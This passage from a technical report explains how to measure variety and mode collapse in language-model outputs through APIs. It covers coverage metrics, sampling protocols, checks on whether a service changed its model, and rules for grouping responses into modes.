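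A close precedent is *Sample What You Say* (2026), which trains language models to draw numbers from a stated probability distribution. It measures error by total variation distance, split into a coverage part and a shape part. The coverage part includes half the target probability of every outcome the model never produced. If the target is the reference distribution, missing only E would add 0.025 to the error, which is half the gap between the sample's weighted coverage (0.95) and 1.

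The weights matter most when a sample is narrow. In the next table, mode A has a reward of 1.0 and the other modes have 0.9. The last row takes its weights from the reward-weighted target, with β set to 0.033 so that the reward gap is 3β.

| Weights | Coverage if the sample finds only A | Coverage if it finds A to D |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Rewards | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| Reference probabilities | 0.40 | 0.95 |
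| Reward-weighted target | 0.93 | 0.99 |

A developer can take these weights from the training rewards, but an outside auditor usually has to take them from human ratings, from how often each mode appears in human answers or from a reference model, or else weight the modes equally. A developer who used the reward-weighted target could report 93% coverage for a model that only ever answers A. The figure would accurately show that the model reaches what training valued most, but readers could not tell from it that the model had completely lost the other four acceptable answers.

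Including too many modes can produce a false finding of low coverage. If an auditor added 15 far-fetched but valid modes to the list and weighted them all equally, a sample that included all of A to E would drop from full coverage to 25%. Published lists raise a milder version of this problem. Kirsten and colleagues asked models to write about a famous physicist and compared the names with a Wikipedia list. The models named about 6% of the physicists on it. The comparison gives an obscure physicist the same weight as Einstein, although the prompt asked for someone famous, and weights based on fame would probably have produced a higher figure. The low figure still shows how few people the models mention, but it doesn't establish that they should have mentioned most of the list. Kirsten and colleagues also caution that such lists are incomplete and may be biased.

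An auditor can limit this freedom by fixing the list of answers and their weights before collecting any responses, and by publishing the equal-weight figure next to any other. If the two figures differ sharply, readers can see that the result depends on a judgement about which answers matter.

### The coverage profile and best-of-N

Best-of-N is a search method that draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Its success depends on how badly the model underweights useful responses. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this with the coverage profile. Let q be a comparison distribution, such as that of the training data, and let p be the model's distribution. For a random prompt and a response y drawn from q, the coverage profile at N is

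the probability that q(y) / p(y) ≥ N

A small value is good, despite the name. It means the model rarely gives a response less than 1/N of that response's probability under the comparison distribution.

The definition concerns full responses, but the five modes can illustrate it. With the reference as q and the concentrated model as p, the ratio is 0.43 for A and 8.63 for each of B to E, which together have a reference probability of 0.60. The coverage profile is therefore 0.60 at any N up to 8.63 and zero above that. With a reward gap of 10β, it would stay at 0.60 until N reached about 8,800. Making up for the lost variety takes a modest number of draws in the first case and an impractical number in the second. The order-2 Hill numbers for the two cases, 1.15 and 1.00, differ much less.

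The coverage profile is connected to best-of-N through the model's total probability of giving a successful response. Suppose that the comparison distribution always gives a successful response to a prompt, and that the coverage profile for that prompt is c. The responses with a ratio below N then have a total probability of 1 − c under the comparison distribution. The model gives each of them more than 1/N of its probability under that distribution, so it gives them more than (1 − c)/N in total. When c is small, a few times N draws from the model will therefore very probably include at least one successful response. Chen and colleagues prove that, with a number of draws proportional to N, the expected reward of best-of-N falls short of the comparison distribution's by an amount of the same order as the coverage profile.

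They also describe a good coverage profile as necessary for best-of-N to succeed, but this can hold only for the hardest tasks that a given profile allows. In the example, every mode is acceptable, so a single draw always succeeds even though the profile at N = 8 is 0.60. The profile matters if a task rules out A, for instance because the user has already tried it. Then 60% of draws from the reference distribution are acceptable, compared with only 7% of draws from the concentrated model.

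The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it can stay low even when the model has almost stopped producing a small group of responses. On a graph reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that the divergence from the training data kept falling during training while the coverage profile sometimes got worse. For large N, the profile predicted success better than the divergence did.

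An auditor with only an API can't calculate the profile. The formula requires responses from the comparison distribution and the probability of each one under both distributions. Counting repeats can't supply these probabilities, because a long response may never occur twice in any feasible sample, and a response the model has not produced could have a probability of one in a thousand or one in a trillion. Chen and colleagues state that the profile can't be estimated in general because the density of the data distribution is unknown, except when a model is trained to imitate a teacher model whose log-probabilities are available. An auditor who can sample both an earlier and a later model could compare the frequencies of a few common modes, but this measure would be much coarser and would fail for any mode missing from the later model's sample.

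### Scores that add similarity or quality

The measures so far treat two responses as either the same answer or different answers. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2023) introduced in *The Vendi Score*, accepts degrees of similarity. The user supplies a function that gives each pair of responses a similarity, with 1 for a response compared with itself. For n responses, these values form an n × n table, or matrix, K. The function has to be positive semidefinite, a condition which ensures that K has no negative eigenvalues. (Eigenvalues are numbers that summarise how many independent patterns a matrix contains.) Writing λᵢ for the eigenvalues of K/n, which sum to one, the score is

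exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

If responses in the same mode have a similarity of 1 and responses in different modes have a similarity of 0, the nonzero eigenvalues are the modes' shares of the sample. The Vendi score then equals the Hill number of order 1. A sample of 20 draws that split 8, 5, 4, 2 and 1 among the five modes would score 4.12.

Intermediate similarities lower the score. With five equally frequent modes and a similarity of 0.7 between any two of them, the score is 2.42 instead of 5. Answers to one prompt share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so a general-purpose similarity function may assign substantial similarity even to distinct answers. An auditor can't read 2.42 as a count of answers, or compare it with a score from a different similarity function. The score doesn't require an explicit mode rule, but choosing a similarity function involves the same judgements. The score also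 doesn't measure quality, and Friedman and Dieng recommend pairing it with a separate quality measure.

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, combine variety and quality in one number. They imagine a user who reads responses one after another and, after each, asks for another with probability t, the user's patience. A response earns its quality score u if it belongs to a new mode and nothing if it repeats an earlier one. For k responses, the utility is

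[(1 − t) / (1 − t^k)] × Σ t^(i−1) uᵢ

where the sum includes only those positions i at which a new mode appears. The fraction in front makes the weights of all k positions sum to one. Zhang and colleagues set t to 0.8 and k to 10, and obtain u by mapping the output of a reward model to a scale from 1 to 10.

At these settings the first response carries 22% of the total weight. A model that repeats one answer of quality 8 therefore scores 1.79, while ten different answers of that quality score 8. If every response in the five-mode example had a quality of 8, the expected utility would be 4.44 before concentration and 2.29 after.

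Readers can't tell from the combined utility score whether variety or quality produced it. A model that repeats one perfect answer scores 2.24, while a model that gives ten different answers, each of quality 3, scores 3. The ranking depends on the chosen patience, since at t = 0 only the first response counts. It also depends on the reward model, which may give conventional answers higher scores. Zhang and colleagues report the number of distinct modes separately, and this number can rank models differently from utility. Llama-3.2-1B averaged more distinct modes than Llama-3.1-8B (6.74 against 5.24) but had lower utility (2.81 against 3.76). An auditor investigating mode collapse needs the separate figures, though someone choosing a model for brainstorming may prefer the combined score.

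### Matching the measure to the question

For an audit of repetition, the repeat probability is the most direct choice because it measures how likely two users are to get the same answer. The order 1 effective number is a useful addition if losing less common answers matters. The next table lists what each measure requires besides the draws. All except the Vendi score and the coverage profile need a mode rule. Estimates from small samples can be biased.

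| Question | Measure | What it leaves out | Are samples alone enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many answers can the model give? | Number of modes (order 0) | How often each appears | No, a sample gives only a minimum |
| How many modes does it effectively use, counting less common ones? | Exponential of Shannon entropy (order 1) | Which modes they are, and their quality | Yes, as an estimate |
| How often do two users get the same answer? | Repeat probability, or its inverse (order 2) | Most of the detail about rare modes | Yes |
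| How many different correct answers will K attempts yield? | Expected correct modes in K draws | Whether accuracy or variety explains the number | Yes, with a correctness check |
| How varied are the correct answers? | Pairwise correct-mode diversity | How often the model is correct | Yes, with a correctness check and at least two correct responses |
| How much of a known list turns up? | Mode coverage | Frequencies, and answers missing from the list | No, it needs the list |
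| How much of the value on that list turns up? | Weighted mode coverage | Frequencies, and answers missing from the list | No, it needs the list and the weights |
| How far is the output from the reference distribution? | Total variation distance | Whether the change added or removed variety | No, it needs the reference probabilities |
| Can best-of-N make up for underweighted responses? | Coverage profile | How far each ratio lies above or below N | No, it needs response probabilities from both distributions |
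| How varied are responses that differ by degrees? | Vendi score | Quality | Yes, with a similarity function |
| How much does a patient reader gain from repeated requests? | NoveltyBench utility | Whether quality or variety explains the score | Yes, with a quality score |

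## Collecting independent responses through an API

The standard estimates of mode probabilities assume that draws are independent and come from the same distribution. An API doesn't guarantee either condition, because providers can reuse stored replies, send requests to different machines, and change a model while it is in service. They also limit which settings a customer can choose. An auditor therefore has to plan the requests and keep a record detailed enough to check later whether the assumptions held.

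### What an auditor can control

Temperature is one of several decoding settings, which control how the software picks tokens. Two others, top_p and top_k, discard unlikely tokens. Top_p keeps the smallest set of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, and top_k keeps a chosen number of the most likely tokens. An auditor could vary these settings to test whether a repetitive model can produce answers that the usual settings suppress.

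This test is almost impossible on the leading models of late 2026. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top_p and requests for log-probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities) unless they set reasoning effort to "none". Reasoning effort controls how much a model reasons in text before it answers. GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model, doesn't offer "none". Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, top_p and top_k, and warns that some values return an error. Thinking, Anthropic's term for this reasoning, is always on. The service also rejects prefill, in which a developer writes the opening words of the reply and the model continues from there.

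Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives the exact limits for two earlier Claude models, which it offers on its Bedrock platform. AWS's pages *Claude Fable 5.1* and *Claude Fable 5* differ slightly on top_p.

| Model | Temperature | top_p | Can reasoning be turned off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Remove | Remove | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | Only with reasoning off | Yes |
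| Claude Fable 5.2 | Omit | Omit | No |
| Claude Fable 5.1 on Bedrock | 1.0 or unset | 0.99 or unset | No |
| Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock | 1.0 or unset | At least 0.99 and below 1.0, or unset | No |

Even the permitted top_p values allow little experimentation, because a top_p of 0.99 removes at most 1% of the probability at each token. For these models, an auditor measures default behaviour and cannot vary the temperature to separate the effect of decoding from that of the weights, so decoding could still explain low variety. OpenAI's smaller models accept other temperatures with reasoning off, but the results may not hold for their usual mode, with reasoning on.

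Losing log-probabilities matters less than it seems when a model reasons before answering, because log-probabilities for the final reply would give the answer's probability only after one particular piece of reasoning. The answer's overall probability is an average over all the reasoning the model might have produced. If half of the reasoning runs settled on mode A and half on mode B, each reply could show a probability near 1 for its own answer, and the auditor would still have to repeat the whole request many times to discover the even split.

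Intermediaries can hide these limits. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, ignores temperature, top_p and top_k for Claude Opus 4.7 instead of returning an error. Someone who tried five temperatures there would collect five samples from the same distribution and might conclude that temperature has no effect on variety. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter also ignored its reasoning effort setting for Claude 4.6 and newer models, so identical requests sent before and after that date could have run at different effort levels.

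### A sampling protocol

Each prompt should have several acceptable answers but ask for exactly one. If it doesn't ask for one, some responses will offer a choice, as many did when Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors about time. The prompt should also specify every important detail, because OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as more likely than earlier models to ask the user for clarification. Prompts with a single right answer are useful as controls, because if their answers vary, some of the variety elsewhere may be error too.

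Every fresh request should contain the same prompt and the same system prompt (standing instructions that a developer sends along with the user's message). Tools such as web search should be off, since their results change over time. The system prompt can change how much the responses vary, so a result obtained without one may not hold for a product that uses one. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra "may use recurring phrases across sessions" and advises developers to specify the writing style they need, though this remark concerns phrasing and not the choice of answer.

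The auditor should set the effort level explicitly, because defaults differ between models. Claude Fable 5.2 defaults to high effort and Claude Opus 5.5 to medium, so comparing them at their defaults would confound differences between the models with differences in the amount of reasoning. To study the effect of effort itself, the auditor can sample every prompt at every level and report the levels separately.

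The auditor should also treat paraphrases as a separate factor. Suppose an auditor writes five versions of a prompt, and the service always gives the same answer to a given version, but a different answer for each of the five. Pooling equal numbers of draws from each version would give a repeat probability of 0.2, or five effective modes, even though everyone who used a given wording got the same answer. The auditor should draw repeatedly from each version and calculate the repeat probability within versions. The auditor should separately report how often draws from different versions match, which shows whether users can get a different answer by rewording the question.

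Spreading the draws over time reduces the influence of any temporary state of the service. For 40 draws per prompt, the auditor could take ten on each of four days, at different hours. Sending the prompts in random order prevents a change in the service from affecting only one of them. An auditor comparing two models should interleave their requests for the same reason. Stretching the collection over months, however, makes it more likely that the service will change partway through.

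Some requests will not produce a usable answer, and the auditor should record these rather than just replace them. On Bedrock, a refusal by Claude Fable 5.1 comes with the standard success code and a field marking it as a refusal, so software that checks only for errors would record it as an ordinary response. AWS warns that this model refuses materially more often than earlier Claude models. The classifiers that trigger these refusals cover cybersecurity and the life sciences, so they may never affect an audit of story openings but might affect one that asks for laboratory methods.

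Dropping refusals can distort the result if some answers trigger them more than others. In the five-mode example, suppose a filter blocks every response in modes D and E. The service then refuses 15% of requests. Among the remaining responses, A, B and C have shares of 0.471, 0.294 and 0.235, which raises the repeat probability from 0.275 to 0.363. Users do see less variety, but an auditor who discarded the refusals would have no evidence that the filter caused it.

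Truncation can cause a similar bias. Each request sets a maximum number of tokens, and Anthropic counts thinking towards it, so a response can stop before any text appears. Even with a somewhat higher limit, answers that take longer to reason out or write will be cut off more often, and dropping them would favour modes with short answers. The auditor can set a generous limit and count the responses that still reach it. Rate-limit errors are less of a concern because they occur before the model has produced an answer, and the auditor can resend those requests. Timeouts are more of a concern because long responses are more likely to time out.

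For each draw, the log should contain:

- the full request and the raw response, including the stated reason for stopping
- the model name requested, and the name returned if the service gives one
- the effort level, token limit and any other settings
- the platform, region and time
- the version of the API and of the client software

The last item matters because a software update can change a request even if the auditor edits nothing. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, on 21 October 2026 the company released client libraries that use a new API version by default. Keeping the raw responses is just as important, since a later auditor may be unable to collect them again. For example, Anthropic gave two months' notice that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its API on 30 November.

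### How draws become dependent or mixed

The most obvious source of dependence is shared context. If an auditor asks for another answer in the same conversation, the model's input includes its previous answers, and it may avoid or imitate them. Asking for ten answers in one response has the same effect. Both are reasonable ways to get more variety, but neither measures how often two separate users receive the same answer. Some services also store a conversation or its reasoning on the server between requests, so the auditor has to check that each request starts a new conversation.

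A cache can make draws dependent even when they share no context. Prompt caching, which OpenAI and Anthropic both offer, should not cause this, because it reuses the computation on the prompt but still generates a new response each time. Caching the responses themselves is a serious problem. If the second of two draws has a 20% chance of being a stored copy of the first, the chance of a match in the reference example rises from 0.275 to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.275, or 0.42. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, noted that one host of open models, Fireworks AI, disclosed semantic caching, which returns a stored response when a new prompt is close enough in meaning to an old one. Rewording the prompt may not prevent this. Long responses that match word for word may be stored copies, particularly if they arrive unusually quickly.

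Routing can mix several distributions in one sample. On Bedrock, requests for Claude Fable 5.1 from most regions go to whichever data centre AWS selects, within a wider area or anywhere in the world. This may not affect the responses if every site runs the same model in the same way, but a customer can't verify that. Fallback is a clearer source of mixing because it changes the model. If a developer enables it, Anthropic retries requests that Claude Fable 5.2 declines, using an older model such as Claude Opus 5. An auditor should leave this option off to avoid recording responses from two models under one name.

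Mixing distributions makes a service look more varied than its parts are on average, just as pooling responses from several models does. Suppose half of the draws come from the reference distribution, which has a repeat probability of 0.275, and half from the concentrated one, which has 0.867. The average is 0.571, but the mixture's repeat probability is 0.478, because two draws from different distributions match less often than that average.

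An update midway through collection affects the pooled sample in much the same way, and providers don't always rename a model when they update it. On 3 November 2026, Anthropic's release notes announced a text watermark for Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all already in service, without mentioning new names. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* gave 10 November as the completion date for Bedrock. For up to a week, text from the same named model could be watermarked on one platform but not on another.

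This watermark may affect repetition. It is a statistical pattern in word choice that someone with a secret key can detect. Anthropic explains in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) that the choice between suitable next words depends on the key and a few preceding words instead of an ordinary random number. The company reports that internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability, but this does not address variety across many replies to the same prompt. If two replies begin with the same words, the same key and preceding words will influence the next choice in both, so they may be more likely to continue alike. The size of the effect would depend on how much other randomness remains and how often the key changes, and it could be negligible.

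If the key stays fixed, the draws are still independent, but they probably come from a narrower distribution than the model would produce without the watermark. The repeat probability would be correct for the service, since two users would get the same answer more often, but it would overstate how concentrated the model itself is. An auditor could partly test for this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose text may not reliably carry the watermark at a non-default temperature. The test would compare repetition at the default temperature with repetition at a temperature very slightly below it. The token probabilities would hardly differ, so a clear drop in repetition at the lower temperature would point to the watermark. No difference would be inconclusive, because the watermark might be present in both samples.

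### Checking that the same model is answering

Logs show what the auditor requested, but the responses themselves are better evidence of whether the service changed. Model equality testing compares a sample from the service with a reference sample, collected with the same prompts and settings, and asks whether both could have come from the same distribution. The version that Gao and colleagues recommend uses this statistic:

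average similarity within the reference sample + average similarity within the service sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples

If the two distributions are the same, responses from different samples resemble each other as much as responses from the same sample, and the expected value is zero. To check whether a positive value could be due to chance, the auditor can combine the two samples, divide them at random many times and recalculate the value each time. An original value larger than nearly all of the recalculated ones is evidence that the distributions differ. Gao and colleagues measure similarity by counting the positions at which two responses have the same token or character, since long responses rarely match exactly.

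An auditor with a mode rule can instead give two responses a similarity of 1 if they share a mode and 0 if they don't. The first two terms are then the two repeat probabilities. In the example, a draw from the reference distribution matches a draw from the concentrated one with probability 0.3855, so the expected value is 0.275 + 0.867 − 2 × 0.3855, or 0.371, which equals the sum of the squared differences between the mode probabilities. The two versions complement each other because a change of style could trigger the test on wording even if the model chose each answer as often as before.

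In simulations with 25 prompts, an average of ten responses per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test on wording had a median power (the chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4%. Each change was either a watermark or quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to reduce computing costs. The test was much less likely to detect a small reduction in precision, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It always detected a switch to a different model, except between some closely related Llama models, where its power was about 75%.

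Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. They compared each endpoint with the released weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision and flagged the 11 that differed from both. These included all of Perplexity's endpoints, and the printed examples suggest a loss of variety. Asked to continue a paragraph about a book, Perplexity's version gave the same publisher and year in all three examples, whereas no two of the three continuations from the original weights agreed on both. Three examples are weak evidence, but they illustrate how a host's software might make an open model more repetitive without further training by the developer. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the hosts that passed every test, and the paper states that no host learned of the results before publication. Any of the hosts may have changed its software since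 then, so the results may not describe their current endpoints.

The rank-based uniformity test, presented at ICLR in 2026, needs only one response from the service for each prompt. The auditor uses a trusted copy of the model to generate many responses to the same prompt and to score every response, including the service's, based on how likely its tokens are. The auditor then ranks the service's response among the others. If the service runs the same model, every rank is equally likely, so with 100 local responses each rank has a 1 in 101 chance, ignoring ties. Over many prompts, the ranks should be spread evenly. A service that strongly favoured the most likely wording would tend to produce too many ranks at one end. Because the auditor doesn't have to repeat any prompt, a dishonest host would also find it harder to recognise the test and serve the genuine model only to the auditor.

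The rank-based test requires weights that the auditor can run, so it can't be used on closed models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Model equality testing needs only a reference sample, which for a closed model can come from the same API at an earlier date. Comparing the two samples can reveal a change between those dates, but it can't show that either sample came from the model the provider named.

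To detect changes in a closed model, an auditor should collect a reference sample on the first day and repeat the same prompts on each later day of sampling. Gao and colleagues limited most responses to 50 tokens, but some models may use their first 50 tokens for reasoning. Checks on those models need complete responses, which cost more. If the model hasn't changed, ten independent tests at the 5% level still have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so the auditor should divide the 5% among the planned tests. If a test still finds a difference, the auditor should make separate estimates from the responses collected before and after the change. If it finds none, pooling the responses is reasonable, although the model may have changed by too little for the test to detect.

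## Deciding when two responses count as the same

After collecting the responses, the auditor has to sort them into modes, and no general rule exists for doing this. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, interviewed 13 researchers who work with language models. One of them had asked a model for stories about a boy and his pet. The plots varied, but every story featured a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, and she wondered whether that made the stories similar. An auditor would count many modes when sorting these stories by plot but only one when sorting them by the characters' names.

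The auditor therefore has to decide which responses should count as the same before choosing a method to detect them. The method can then make two kinds of error. A false split puts responses that count as the same into different modes, and a false merge puts responses that count as different into one mode.

### Ways of grouping responses

Exact matching after normalisation is the easiest method to check. A program removes superficial differences, such as capitalisation and punctuation, and groups responses whose remaining text is identical. This suits prompts that ask for a number or a name, but it still separates "Paris" from "It's Paris", and deleting all punctuation would merge 1.5 with 15. Extracting the final answer first prevents many false splits. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) groups multiple-choice responses by the chosen option, and responses to maths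 problems by whether their final answers are mathematically equal, so 1/2 matches 0.5. Both rules ignore the reasoning, so they don't suit an auditor interested in different methods of solution.

An executable verifier, such as ModeBench's, checks whether a response is correct and then computes a description of the solution. Correct responses with the same description form a mode. In one ModeBench task, a short Python program must return a divisor of each of four numbers, other than 1 and the number itself, and the list of returned divisors defines the mode. If one of the numbers is 15, returning 3 and returning 5 count as different modes, although both divisors give the same factorization, 3 × 5. If all four numbers are even, a program that always returns 2 shares a mode with one that returns 2 for even numbers and 3 for odd ones, even though they return different results for 9. The verifier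 works as designed in both cases, but an auditor might want a different rule.

Deciding whether two free-text responses are the same usually requires judging what they mean. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, treat two responses as equivalent if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. Their procedure compares each new response with one member of each existing group. It attaches the question to both responses, since "Paris" on its own asserts nothing, and a small language model classifies each direction as entailment, contradiction or neither. The new response joins a group if both directions are entailments, and starts its own if it matches no existing group. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 responses by hand and found that the classifier was 92.7% accurate on one set of questions and 95.5% accurate on another.

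Those were mostly short factual answers. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) tried the same method on responses of several sentences. Almost every response contained a unique detail, so the measured inconsistency was too high to reveal differences between models. One extra detail can cause a false split. In an example from *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024), the method separates two correct descriptions of mammals because only one adds "like humans and dogs". False merges are likely when the wording matters. "It never runs out" and "It always has power left" entail each other, but a copywriter would count them as two slogans for a battery.

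Embeddings replace the yes-or-no judgement with a similarity score. An embedding model turns each response into a vector, or list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. The auditor calculates the cosine similarity of every pair, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, and links pairs above a chosen threshold to form groups. The two descriptions of mammals score highly, which is the paper's reason for preferring this measure to mutual entailment. But "take the tablets before meals" and "take the tablets after meals" are also likely to score highly, and a threshold strict enough to separate them could split "Paris" from a long paragraph recommending Paris. Zhang and colleagues found that ready-made similarity scores based on word overlap and on embeddings diverged from human judgement.

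The most flexible method is to ask a model whether two responses count as the same under a written rule. It is also the hardest to check, because the model may not apply the rule consistently. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a classifier on their own judgements. Under their rule, two responses differ only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot and different character names count as the same. A judge that gave names too much weight would count those stories as different, and would count two stories with different plots as the same if their characters shared names.

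They labelled 1,100 pairs and used 1,000 for training. On the other 100, the classifier agreed with them 79% of the time, though with so few test pairs the true rate could plausibly be from 70% to 86%. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports 78% for another classifier trained on the same labels. GPT-4o and o1-mini, prompted with the question, agreed with people less often. Newer models may do better, but an auditor who uses one as a judge has to test it.

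### How errors change the counts

Suppose 100 draws from the concentrated version of the five-mode example contain 94 responses in A, three in B, two in C, one in D and none in E. The table compares the correct grouping with two faulty ones, one that counts ten paraphrases of A as ten separate answers and one that merges C and D into A.

| | Correct grouping | Ten false splits | C and D merged into A |
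|---|---|---|---|
| Group sizes | 94, 3, 2, 1 | 84, 3, 2 and eleven groups of 1 | 97, 3 |
| Modes seen | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| Estimated total number of modes | 4 | 41.5 | 2 |
| Estimated missing mass | 1% | 11% | 0% |
| Repeat probability | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.94 |

The estimated missing mass is the share of draws that are singletons (modes seen once). The estimated total number of modes comes from Chao1, which extrapolates from how many modes were seen once and how many twice. Singletons count as evidence of unseen modes in both estimates, so ten paraphrases are enough to make a highly repetitive model appear to have dozens of unseen answers. Ten extra singletons is the worst case, because any paraphrases that matched each other would be grouped together. The repeat probability changes much less, since most pairs still match. The false merges involve only three responses, but they remove half the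 observed modes and reduce the estimated missing mass to zero, even though E is missing from the sample.

Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, showed how the threshold for a match affected their own estimates. They were collecting short instructions, such as "no filler words", that improve a model's performance on a task, and wanted to estimate how many they had not yet found. For each of five benchmarks, they gathered 180 candidates and grouped them by word overlap, the number of words two instructions share divided by the number of distinct words across both. With a minimum overlap of 0.5, nearly every instruction formed its own group, and the estimated chance that the next one would be new stayed near 100%. With a minimum of 0.25, the estimated totals from the same data ranged from about 191 instructions for one benchmark to about 550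 for another.

Spangher and colleagues describe their estimates as upper bounds on novelty because grouping by word overlap separates paraphrases and so inflates the number of singletons. But false merges lower the estimates, so the estimates are upper bounds only if false merges are rare. For example, "Avoid long answers" and "avoid short answers" share two of four different words, an overlap of 0.5, so even the stricter threshold would merge these opposite instructions.

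### When pairwise matches conflict

Sorting responses into groups assumes that matching is transitive, meaning that if X matches Y and Y matches Z, then X matches Z. Exact matching and verifiers guarantee this, because they give each response one description and compare the descriptions. Pairwise judgements do not. The paper on military simulations also describes a looser rule, which requires entailment in only one direction and no contradiction. Consider three responses to a crisis:

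- X: raise readiness and open talks
- Y: raise readiness
- Z: raise readiness and close the port

If two responses match whenever either one entails the other, responses X and Z can both match Y without matching each other. This happens when X and Z both entail Y but neither entails the other. Embedding thresholds create similar chains, because several small differences between responses can add up to a large one.

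The result then depends on the clustering method. *VISTA* (2026), a method for auditing models that process images and text, tests every pair for mutual entailment and groups all responses connected by any chain of matches. Under mutual entailment, X, Y and Z would stay separate, but grouping by chains under the looser rule would put all three in one mode. Grouping by chains repairs many false splits, since a response only needs to match one member of its group, but one false match can join two large groups. In the sample of 100, 282 pairs have one response from A and one from B. If the judge had a 1% chance of wrongly matching each of these pairs, independently of the others, there would be a 94% chance of at least one false match, which would merge A and B into one mode.

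Suppose response X matches Y and Y matches Z, but X and Z don't match. Linking every matching pair would put all three in one group. Comparing each new response with only one member of each group avoids some of these chains and saves work, since testing every pair in a sample of 100 takes 4,950 comparisons. But the result can depend on the order of the responses. If Y comes first, X and Z both match it and there is one mode. If X and Z come first, they form two modes, and Y joins whichever the program checks first. Zhang and colleagues' procedure adds more randomness by picking a random member of each group for the comparison. An auditor using such a method can shuffle the responses several times and report how much the number of modes changes.

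*Sample then Identify* (2024) acknowledges that in open-ended tasks, one response may match a second and the second a third without the first matching the third. It counts how many responses match each one and rescales the resulting frequencies, which might not otherwise sum to a fixed total. Rescaling produces usable scores but doesn't resolve which responses belong together. For the repeat probability, the auditor can skip grouping and use the share of pairs that match. In the crisis example, two of the three pairs match. Putting all the responses in one group would count all three pairs as matches, and splitting them into two groups would count only one.

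### Narrowing in story structure

Methods can also disagree because they measure different features of a text. Karouzos and colleagues found that stories from the fully trained Olmo 3 models had become much more alike according to embeddings, but were still logically distinct according to a score based on entailment and contradiction. For example, two stories about a lighthouse keeper who finds a letter can contradict each other on every name and event and still feel like the same story.

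*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (ICML workshop, 2026) directly examines two structural features of stories, the emotional arc (how the mood rises and falls) and the type of opening. Variety collapsed in both, even in models trained with techniques designed to preserve diversity. Earlier evaluations had judged those techniques by wording and embeddings, so they could have missed this loss. The paper's preliminary diagnosis is that training exploited and amplified preferences implicit in the reward. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) likewise reports that post-training reduces variation in theme, emotion and style. It criticizes scores based on repeated words or embedding distances because they don't specify which properties of a story are worth preserving.

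An auditor who cares about structure can have a judge assign each story an arc and an opening type, then group stories with identical labels. The matches are transitive because the judge labels each story separately. But broad categories repeat even in varied writing. With five opening types, the repeat probability can't fall below 0.2, so the auditor needs to compare the results with those for human stories or an earlier model's stories, labelled the same way.

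If there are no obvious categories of this kind, embeddings can still show how the responses cluster. Averaging the embedding distance over all pairs of responses avoids having to set a threshold for counting two as the same. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel) uses this average as its measure of semantic diversity. But the average can hide near-duplicates. For example, four responses might form two close pairs, with a distance of 0.1 within each pair and 0.8 between responses in different pairs. Their average distance is 0.567, the same as for four responses that are all 0.567 apart.

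*PLDiv* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) proposes a score that separates these cases. In its simplest version, every response starts as its own group. As the distance threshold rises from zero, two groups merge when it reaches the distance between their closest members. The score is a quarter of the sum of the squared distances at which merges occur. In the sample with two close pairs, merges occur at 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which gives 0.165. In the evenly spaced sample, all three merges occur at 0.567, which gives 0.241. Near-duplicates add almost nothing to the score, so an auditor can use it to tell whether a sample spreads out or forms a few tight clusters, without having to pick a single threshold.

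PLDiv is a poor measure of repetition. Ba and colleagues prove that adding an exact duplicate leaves the score unchanged, which they consider desirable for measuring dataset diversity. If 100 draws contain only four different texts, the score is the same whether the split is 94, 3, 2 and 1 or 25 each. Because PLDiv squares distances, an isolated response, such as a refusal or a garbled reply, also has a large influence on the score. An auditor can therefore use PLDiv to supplement a repeat probability after setting aside unusable responses, but it will miss any differences the embedding model misses.

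### Validating a mode rule

Before reading the responses, the auditor should write a rule for when two of them count as the same, clearly enough that a stranger could apply it. For metaphors about time, two responses might match if they compare time to the same kind of thing, so that a river matches a stream but not an ocean. The rule should also cover responses that give several answers or none.

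People then label a few hundred pairs under this rule, without seeing how the automatic method grouped them. Pairs are easier to judge than whole samples. Tevet and Berant, cited by Guo and colleagues, concluded that people struggle to rate the diversity of sets of more than ten sentences. For *GENIE* (2026), a measure of novelty in stories, annotators judged similarity one feature at a time. The researchers selected four annotators through a pilot of 100 judgements and had two people label each pair. Agreement was highest on narrative perspective, which has few possible answers. Each annotator received $150 for 1,500 judgements, which took about five hours. At that rate, two labels for each of 300 pairs would cost $60, although judging whole responses could take longer. If people often disagree, the rule is too vague and needs rewriting before anyone concludes that the automatic method is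 at fault.

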